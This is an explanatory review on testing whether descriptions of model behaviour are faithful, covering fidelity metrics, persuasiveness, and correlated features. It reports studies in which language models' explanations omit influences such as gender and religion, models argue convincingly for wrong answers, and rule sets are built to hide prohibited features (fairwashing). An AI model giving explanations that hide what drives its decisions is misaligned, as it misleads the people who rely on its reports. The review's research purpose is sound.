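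Researchers now often test separately for descriptions that are too broad and too narrow. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a language model writes new examples from the description, and a description that is too broad scores badly because many of these examples fail to activate the unit. The model also uses the description to recognise known activating examples, and a description that is too narrow scores badly because it misses some. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write descriptions and another to test them, including difficult cases where the unit is inactive but a similar one fires. These cases would expose a faulty description like "years 2000 and 2001" more often than random text would.

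A label's error rate can change greatly when only the test set changes. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied a network that classifies photographs of scenes. One neuron had the label "central reservation", meaning the strip that divides a road. It fired on 96% of Google Images results for central reservations and on 85% of Google images that showed something else. On photographs from ADE20K, a research collection, it fired on 45% of those that showed something else.

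For most of the labels that Dalal and colleagues report, error rates were lower on ADE20K than on Google Images, and they conclude that the Google Images rates hold as upper limits. The label "cross walk" is one exception. When they counted only activations above 40% of a neuron's maximum, its false-alarm rate was 1.5% on Google Images and 9.8% on ADE20K. Taking the first figure as a limit would underestimate the errors by a factor of more than six.

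### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified copy of a model describes it without the ambiguity of prose, because researchers can run both on the same inputs and test how well the copy predicts the original's outputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They made the copies by replacing detailed vectors inside the network with cruder ones.

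The original models were trained on 200,000 strings of brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict which bracket should close a pair that had opened at least ten positions earlier. The models were perfect on arrangements that had appeared in training with different types of bracket, almost perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

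One copy of the model kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. On familiar arrangements of brackets, it made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, their predictions differed considerably because the original still succeeded and the copy didn't. Anyone who had studied the copy would have expected the original to do badly on them too.

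Another copy, in which the model attended to a single earlier bracket instead of several, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. So a close match on familiar inputs doesn't indicate whether a copy will make the model look better or worse than it is on other inputs.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest in tasks that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But more deeply nested Java produced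 no noticeable gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next, so the detail lost in simplification mattered less.

This last result means that a description can hold on unfamiliar inputs, but it fails where the model relies on something the description leaves out. The four-dimensional copy was based on vectors from 1,000 training strings, and a feature that is rare or weak in those strings can disappear from the copy even if the model depends on it for other inputs. Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. Some cells in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and researchers could not have discovered this by showing the cells simple bars and grids.

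The models in these experiments were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying many components at once would produce larger gaps, but they didn't test this.

### Small exceptions

A description can also fail within its tested range if it leaves out a small region. Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND partly to measure such failures. Because they wrote the functions, they knew where every exception was. In some of the numerical functions, values close to the function's average replace the normal outputs over an interval of 5 to 20 units, which is 2% to 8% of the range the describer could test (−128 to 128). The researchers even warned the describer that the function might behave differently over some interval.

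The best describer was GPT-4 working as an agent, choosing its own queries and revising its ideas as results came in, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues report that language models' descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, including small irregular regions.

In one transcript, the function returned 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, with a steep drop near 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 8.05 for an input of 5 and 1.23 for an input of 7, but its description placed the drop between −6 and 0. The description is badly wrong only between about −6 and 7, so the error has little effect on its overall accuracy, even though that 5% of the range contains the function's only interesting change.

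FIND counts a program for a numerical function as successful if its average squared error is less than a tenth of the function's average squared output. On evenly spaced inputs, the ratio for GPT-4's program is about 0.04, so the program would pass. The tests of prose descriptions are similarly lenient. For a function that returns a country's capital except in one region, two of the ten test questions come from that region, so a description that ignores the exception can still get eight right. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that alter strings of letters scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test, but its programs for those functions reproduced them exactly only 23% of the time.

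Better starting examples helped the agents. Some FIND functions respond to words connected with a topic, and the agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". An agent learns nothing from these about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten words to start from, two of them related to the topic, its score on these functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89. Outside a benchmark, nobody can supply the two related words without already knowing roughly what the function responds to, so a describer has to search for exceptions deliberately.

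These results come from 2023 models, and current ones may well search more widely and read their own data more carefully. But a small exception would still barely change an average score, just as rare refusals barely change it, so testers should also report fidelity separately for each kind of input.

### An account that transferred to new settings

Some compact accounts of a model do hold outside the setting they came from. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested one on nine language models. In their account, a model acts as if it had a single degree of belief about each case, and this number, z, predicts its responses to many different questions.

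The researchers used three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

Twelve of the decisions came in three framings that should be equivalent. For example, the model might read that it should screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that a missed case costs four times as much as a needless screening, or that a bet on the patient having the disease wins four points or loses one. A model that simply weighs up the expected gains and losses should act above a probability of 20% in all three. To predict these decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

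logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here a = 1 means the model acts (for example, by screening the patient), τ is the threshold implied by the question, and logit is the log-odds. β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold, and α allows for a general tendency to act or not. If z is 0.3, τ is 0.2, α is 0 and β is 4, the formula gives a 90% chance that the model acts.

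To test the formula's scope, the researchers estimated α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then did the same with the three settings, and finally changed both framing and setting at once. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than predictions made in a familiar setting. These models often needed a higher probability to act when the question was about a bet, so a formula based on their other decisions would predict too many accepted bets.

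This is a stronger test than a fresh sample from the same source, and the best models did well on it. But the formula can't predict anything from the wording of a case alone. The researchers first have to ask the model other questions about the same patient or player and estimate z from the answers. Someone with only a written account of the model could not do this. Smolin and Wilder also studied only single decisions about yes/no facts, so it is not yet known whether the approach works for longer tasks.

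Even for one model and one case, z can change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Estimates of z from one run still helped predict decisions in another, but they were generally less accurate than estimates from the same run, sometimes much less.

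## Why fluent prose and tidy rules persuade

Most readers of a behaviour description never see a test of its fidelity, so they decide whether to believe it from its wording and what they already think about the model. Persuasiveness, which many papers call plausibility, is how convincing a description is to its readers, whatever its fidelity.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and warn that researchers often confuse the two. They argue that people's ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. Ratings don't measure fidelity either. If the pharmacy's managers rate the analyst's sentence highly, their rating mostly reflects what they expect of a pharmacy chatbot.

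An explanation can improve people's decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

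The examples below, all describing the pharmacy assistant, show the four ways persuasiveness and fidelity can combine. How convincing each example is depends on the reader, so its column is a guess.

| | Most managers would believe it | Most managers would doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | "It declines every message that mentions a child." | "It declines anything that mentions a child, even sun cream, but tells adults any dose they want for themselves." |
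| Low fidelity | "It declines questions about medicine doses." | "It declines messages with an odd number of letters." |

The two high-fidelity descriptions lead to the same predictions, but one spells out consequences that sound like mistakes. The analyst's sentence about doses counts as low fidelity here because it misses most of the refusals, despite its 90% overall agreement. It is also more dangerous than the claim about odd numbers of letters, because managers would ignore or check that claim. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge takes it as the model's real reasoning.

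Most evidence on what makes explanations convincing comes from studies of explanations for single AI answers, or from psychology experiments unrelated to AI. Applying it to descriptions of model behaviour therefore takes some guesswork.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to read a language model's explanations of single answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right. In the experiments that varied length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Many of the questions were too hard for most participants to answer unaided, so they had little except the text to base their estimates on.

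A behaviour description is easy to lengthen in the same way. The analyst could write, "The assistant declines questions about medicine doses, whether the customer asks about tablets, syrups or creams, and whether they give a brand name or a generic one." This sounds like the result of careful testing, but it leads to the same predictions as the short version.

Longer arguments aren't always more persuasive, though. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found almost no relation between an argument's word count and how far it shifted people's opinions. They didn't deliberately vary the length, so their arguments may have been too similar in length for an effect to show.

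### Irrelevant technical detail

The best-known experiments on technical detail are about psychology. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of the explanations. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

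Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results of a study with 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included neuroscience.

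Väth and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022 and got a different result. Each student rated one explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered the ratings of good explanations and barely raised those of bad ones. But every student judged the same psychological finding, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues then ran an online study with 430 people and 18 findings. This time the neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. Several other studies indicate that the effect isn't due to the neuroscience explanations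 being longer.

Participants in these experiments did not judge descriptions of AI models. The nearest equivalent would be adding "a safety classifier scores each query for pharmacological risk" to the analyst's sentence. This wouldn't change which messages a reader expected the assistant to decline, but it might impress managers who know little about chatbots. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that medical terminology may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is wrong. They therefore want researchers to take readers' expertise into account when measuring plausibility.

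### Simplicity

Philosophers have long treated simplicity as a mark of a good explanation. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether other people also prefer simple explanations. Participants chose between explanations with fewer and more causes, such as one disease that accounted for all of a patient's symptoms or two diseases that accounted for them together. They tended to prefer the single cause, and needed disproportionately strong evidence about probabilities to choose the more complex explanation.

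Later results are mixed. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports that simplicity had little or no effect on how probable people thought an explanation was, while how much it explained had a large effect. The paper suggests that simplicity may have mattered less because participants were told the joint probability of the causes. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred explanations that combined several relevant factors to those that named only one.

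So people don't always prefer the shortest rule. But readers of a chatbot description seldom learn how often each behaviour occurs. If stating the probabilities weakened the preference for simplicity, these readers would still have it, and they might prefer "It declines questions about doses" to a more accurate rule with three exceptions. Lakkaraju and Bastani directly tested how people react to short lists of rules in a study of bail decisions, which the next section covers.

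Readers can prefer both simplicity and length, because a long description can still have simple content. The analyst's longer sentence about tablets, syrups and creams, for example, contains only one rule.

### What the reader already expects

The analyst's sentence fits what the managers probably expect of a cautious company. The correct description doesn't, because it seems like bad design for a chatbot to refuse to discuss a child's sun cream but tell adults how much medicine to take. A reader who chose the description that better matched expectations would choose the wrong one.

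Palta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that expectations matter. They compared how likely people rated possible answers to everyday questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with and without an argument about the answer. If two answers of the same kind were a point apart without arguments, they were typically about half a point apart when each came with the same type of argument. Initial impressions still influenced the ratings, but the arguments seemed to weaken that influence.

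Some of that weakening may not be real. Each initial rating was an average of only five people's opinions, so some of the highest and lowest averages were probably extreme by chance. A second group of ratings would be closer to the middle even if nobody had read an argument.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Palta and colleagues also examined whether arguments persuade people of wrong answers. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and had GPT-4o argue for the right answer and for a wrong one. For one question, about where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private, the right answer was the bedroom.

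| | Without an argument | With an argument in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, social situations | 4.10 | 3.84 |
| Wrong answers, social situations | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| Right answers, general common sense | 4.35 | 3.91 |
| Wrong answers, general common sense | 2.41 | 2.86 |

Readers rated wrong answers almost half a point more plausible after seeing arguments for them, but rated right answers less plausible after seeing arguments for those, perhaps because they wondered why anyone would defend something so obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions, and from 1.9 to 1.05 on the others. As with the initial ratings, chance could account for some of this, and the overall change in ratings for the social questions fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

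Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used harder questions, from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. Their 205 participants saw a model's answers with explanations and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Some answers were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to make them seem right. Participants also gave a reason for each rating. When they cited the explanation itself, as they did about 65% of the time, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they cited their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

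This suggests that people who rely on the explanation can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but the comparison exaggerates the problem. Someone who spotted a mistake would probably have given their own knowledge as the reason, so those who cited the explanation were disproportionately people who had missed it. Before the study began, Fan and colleagues had also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy.

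In both experiments, the models argued for answers that the researchers had assigned to them. The results show that a model can write a convincing case for a false claim when asked, but not how often a model's ordinary explanations mislead people. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless cite both experiments as evidence that people find models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong.

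*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use, because its participants judged answers that a model had actually given to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and the table shows four of these groups.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
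|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by this definition, false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted did rise from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided arguments, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance.

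Their results on helpfulness are more striking. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answers already existed, yet participants said in 83.0% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For the model's own reasoning traces, the figure was 56.5%. The traces aren't a reliable account of the computation either, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens*, but they at least came from the model that gave the answers. Participants preferred the explanation that read better, whatever its origin. (Whether readers who feel they understand a model can predict it is the subject of a later section.)

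### Descriptions written by language models

Companies train chat models partly on people's approval of the models' responses. This could make persuasive but inaccurate descriptions more common, because people can easily judge whether a description is clear and sensible, but can't tell whether it is accurate without testing the model it describes.

A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a language model writes ten descriptions of the pharmacy assistant, and a reader chooses the most convincing. If persuasiveness follows a normal distribution, the winner will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft. If fidelity rises in proportion to persuasiveness, with a correlation of ρ between them, the winner's expected advantage in fidelity is

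1.54 × ρ standard deviations

If persuasiveness and fidelity have a correlation of 0.2, a reader who picks the most persuasive of ten drafts gains, on average, 1.54 standard deviations in persuasiveness but only about 0.3 in fidelity. Training on approval is more complicated than choosing one draft out of ten, but it also rewards whatever readers like.

Choosing descriptions by reader approval makes them less accurate only if approval and accuracy are negatively correlated. That could happen if readers dislike the exceptions and caveats that an accurate description often needs. If readers know the model well, the correlation may be strongly positive, and choosing by approval would then make descriptions more accurate.

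All this is an inference about training, and neither of the 2026 papers that discuss it tests it. Palod and colleagues describe their version as speculation, and Herrewijnen and colleagues offer a similar explanation in an opinion paper. A direct test would have the same model, before and after approval training, describe the same black box from the same records, and would then measure how persuasive and faithful the descriptions are. There is also some evidence against the inference, because the explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied came from chat models and did help to predict the models' answers.

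Language models may cause a second problem, even if approval training is harmless. When people had to write detailed, well-organised descriptions themselves, the effort was some sign that they had examined the model closely. A language model can now write such a description in seconds from the same handful of refusals that misled the analyst.

### Clarity and belief

One might object that it makes no sense to distrust a description because it reads well. The objection is right that a description nobody can read is useless, however accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation can match a model's decision process and still be too technical for anyone to act on.

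An explanation can be faithful in a technical sense and still tell readers nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses text classifiers in which one part highlights some of the words and a second part makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually count the highlights as faithful because the second part sees nothing else. But the first part could signal its own decision through the position of the highlights, for example by marking the start of a film review if it is positive and the end if it is negative. The highlighted words would then tell a reader nothing. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model on the positions alone, it predicted the classifiers' decisions on film reviews with up to 69% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. They note that this shows nothing prevented the classifiers from using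 such signals, but doesn't prove that they did.

When a description's fidelity is tested by having people use it to predict the model's behaviour, useful clarity already raises its score. If the pharmacy's managers can't apply a list of 5,000 trigger words, they will make bad predictions from it, and a clearer version will score higher.

Readers need to believe a correct description as well as understand it. Managers may understand the claim that the assistant gives adults any dose they ask about, but if they don't believe it, they won't have a pharmacist check the advice. Correct descriptions therefore need to be persuasive too, and making them deliberately dull or difficult to read would do harm.

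A better approach is to measure persuasiveness and publish it beside fidelity. A group of likely readers could say how strongly they believe the description, and whether they would act on it, before they see any test results. Results for experts and laypeople should be separate, since the neuroscience experiments suggest that technical detail affects them differently. For example, if 80% of managers believed the analyst's sentence but it predicted only 40% of refusals, the pharmacy would know the sentence needed a prominent correction. An accurate description that only 20% believed would need supporting examples.

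Adding arguments against a claim does not reliably replace these figures. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw no explanation, though the groups were small. But Palta and colleagues found that arguments on both sides made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers fell from 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the others, mainly because people became less sure of the right answers.

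## Rules that match a model's outputs but hide what it uses

A fidelity test would show that the analyst's sentence about doses is inaccurate. But some descriptions pass such a test and still lead people to trust a model they would reject if they knew how it made decisions. This can happen when two input features are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. A description can then predict the model's outputs from one feature when the model uses the other.

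Suppose the pharmacy's website has a family-health page, and the messages that mention a child are exactly the ones that customers send from that page. The sentence "It declines messages from the family-health page" then matches the assistant's behaviour on all 1,000 messages, although the assistant doesn't use the page to decide. The pharmacy then redesigns its website. Of the next 1,000 messages, 100 mention a child, but customers send only 50 of those from the family-health page. They also send 100 messages about other things from that page. The sentence now misses 50 refusals and predicts 100 that don't happen, so its fidelity falls from 100% to 85%, below the 90% for "It never declines".

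### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a description can match a model's outputs perfectly and still mislead. They divide features into those users want a model to use (desired), those users think it shouldn't use (prohibited), and those users don't mind either way. They assume that people trust a model if its description includes the desired features, leaves out the prohibited ones and matches the model closely enough. A description is potentially misleading if people would trust the model based on the description but not if they saw the model's real rules.

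The proof is a simple example. Each input consists of two numbers, a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂. The value of x₁ comes from a normal distribution centred on 0, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model B and the description E are

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The two numbers are always equal, so B and E always give the same output and fidelity is 100%. But the model relies entirely on the prohibited feature, which the description omits.

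The description's perfect score depends on the correlation between x₁ and x₂. For the input (1, −1), the model returns 0 and the description predicts 1. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the share of inputs on which the model and the description disagree is arccos(ρ) ÷ π. Fidelity is then about 86% for a correlation of 0.9, 67% for 0.5 and 50% for 0. A tester who samples only inputs with x₁ = x₂ will see none of these failures.

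Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Let L be the share of inputs on which the best possible description disagrees with the model. Let ε_R be the disagreement between the model and the best substitute that uses the desired features and no prohibited ones. Let ε_A be the extra disagreement that results from describing this substitute under the same restriction. Then some description that looks acceptable to users disagrees with the original model on at most

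L + 2ε_R + ε_A

of inputs. If L is 1%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 0.5%, the limit is 5.5%, so a description with at least 94.5% fidelity can hide the prohibited features. The result applies whenever the other features contain enough information to stand in for the prohibited ones, as postcodes often do for race.

### An algorithm that hides features

Lakkaraju and Bastani built such descriptions by adapting MUSE, a method that describes a model with two layers of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a group of cases, such as people charged with a felony, and inner rules state what the model does within that group. MUSE first collects combinations of feature values that are common in the data to use as candidate conditions. It then searches for a high-scoring set of rules, with limits on their number and length. The score is higher when the rules agree with the model more often, have shorter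 conditions, overlap less and cover more cases.

Lakkaraju and Bastani made two changes. They deleted every candidate condition that mentioned a prohibited feature, so the final rules could not contain one. They also added points for each desired feature that appeared somewhere in the rules, whether or not the model used it. The search can still leave out a desired feature if including it would reduce fidelity or simplicity too much.

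Researchers call the deliberate use of such methods fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes fairwashing as building a stand-in that closely matches an unfair model's predictions but has fair-looking explanations. The same thing could happen by accident, because a method that rewards only fidelity and brevity does not favour x₂ over x₁ when both predict the outputs equally well.

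### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their method on bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant must wait in jail until trial. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. It listed 37 features for each defendant and recorded whether they fled or committed a new crime.

The researchers asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the features they wanted most were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. The classifier was right about 83% of the defendants held back for testing. It was itself a short set of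 rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and compare their reactions with those of students who saw only a description of it.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the classifier or one of three rule sets describing it, then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The instructions included a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

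| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the desired features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

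Removing race and gender from the four-feature rules lowered fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points, but trust rose from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

The rules still predicted the classifier's decisions well. The students mistakenly treated the rules as a list of what the classifier used, and decided on that basis whether it was fit for use in court.

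The groups were very small. The percentages seem to correspond to 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. That adds up to 40 students instead of 41, so one answer may be missing. Even so, if the descriptions had made no difference, a gap as wide as 1 of 11 versus 8 of 9 would occur only about once in a thousand studies. The gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that adding the desired features increased trust. The yes/no answers also didn't measure how confident each student was.

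The effect may be unusually likely to appear with bail decisions, because law students know to look for race. People reading about a pharmacy chatbot might not have any objectionable features in mind. The study also used rules designed to mislead, so it doesn't show how often ordinary descriptions have this effect.

The six remaining students explored the classifier interactively with MUSE, which lets users check, for example, how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, which is close to the 9.1% among students who saw the real one, but six people are too few to show that interaction solves the problem. Interaction also helps only readers who think to ask about the right feature.

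### COMPAS and race

A description can also include a feature that the model doesn't use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) warns that this often happens when features are correlated. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history, but not their race. Because both features are correlated with race in American data, a rule that predicts rearrest from race could match the model fairly well. Anyone who took the rule literally would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

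Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It fits a formula that uses a defendant's race, age, gender, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge and whether they reoffended within two years to predict whether they got a medium or high score. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. In its news story, ProPublica wrote that this analysis had "isolated the effect of race".

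In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out what COMPAS used. According to its documentation, the score changes linearly with age, so the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line. They formed a curve instead. The researchers used this curve to estimate how much age contributed to each score, subtracted that amount, and trained several types of model to predict the rest, with and without race as an input. For the most accurate type, including race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

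Their evidence weakens ProPublica's claim but doesn't refute it. Including race slightly reduced the error for all four types of model, on both the general score and a separate score for violent crime. The researchers also lacked defendants' answers to the questions about work, education and drug use that feed into COMPAS, and their age curve was a conjecture. They criticise ProPublica for assuming a straight-line relationship with age, but ProPublica's published table divides defendants into three age bands. Because the formula treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike, the apparent effect of race could still reflect age differences within that group.

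Both teams had only existing records. To find out whether COMPAS responded to race, they would have needed to run it on the same defendant with only the race changed, or at least confirm that race was not among its inputs. But the answer wouldn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. ProPublica also found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score, a difference that exists whichever features produce it.

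### Newer evidence, including language models

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) found that even accurate information can distract people from what a model uses. The study's model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

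Eighty-three people judged eight candidates after seeing each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. Some also saw accuracy figures, and one group saw both these figures and charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was correct, but it didn't reveal that the model used only race and gender. People who saw all of it agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also trusted the model more than people who saw only the profile and prediction. Three of the 83 partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody fully did. The groups had fewer than 30 people each, and the differences between them in ratings of gender bias and overall bias could have been due to chance.

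*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports experiments in which visual explanations that helped people understand biased models also made them notice more bias and trust the models less.

Language models can leave out influential features when they explain their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better-qualified nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and repeated the question 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender. When the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Anyone who relied on its explanations would have expected it to keep choosing the 26-year-old.

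In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for seven language models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model suggests features that might matter, and the system creates two versions of each application that are meant to differ in only one feature. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changes and check whether the changes favour one version more than chance would explain. If they do, and the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of those pairs, the feature counts as a hidden influence.

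Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher than for otherwise identical applicants. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a reason to reject one and as acceptable in the other. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender.

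Neither Matton and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues measured whether these omissions made people trust the models more. Their results show that language models' explanations can hide influential features, as the bail rules did. The evidence for an effect on trust still comes mainly from the small bail study and experiments with simpler models.

### Testing inputs where the features come apart

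The remedy is to test a description on inputs where correlated features appear separately. If testers can query the model, the simplest way is to change one feature of an input and leave the rest alone. The pharmacy could copy its 100 refused messages, remove any mention of a child and send the copies from the same family-health page. The assistant would answer all 100, but the sentence about the page would predict 100 refusals. Testers who have only existing records can look for rare cases that separate the features, such as a message about a child from another page.

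Average fidelity can hide failures even on these paired inputs. A description that doesn't mention a feature predicts the same output for both members of a pair that differ only in that feature. If the model's output changes, the description must be wrong about at least one of them. So if the output changes in a share q of pairs, fidelity across all the paired inputs can be at most

1 − q ÷ 2

If the model changes its decision in 5% of pairs, a description that omits the feature could still score 97.5%. The tester should therefore also report how many of those changes the description predicted, which here is none.

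It can be hard to change just one feature. A different first name may suggest a different ethnicity, age or social class as well as a different gender. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check for such problems, and it rejected 42% of the proposed features. Some unlikely combinations still passed the check, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the unusual combination instead of the religion. Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when features are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. Testing every combination of two yes/no features takes four versions of each input, but ten features take 1,024, so testers have to choose what to test.

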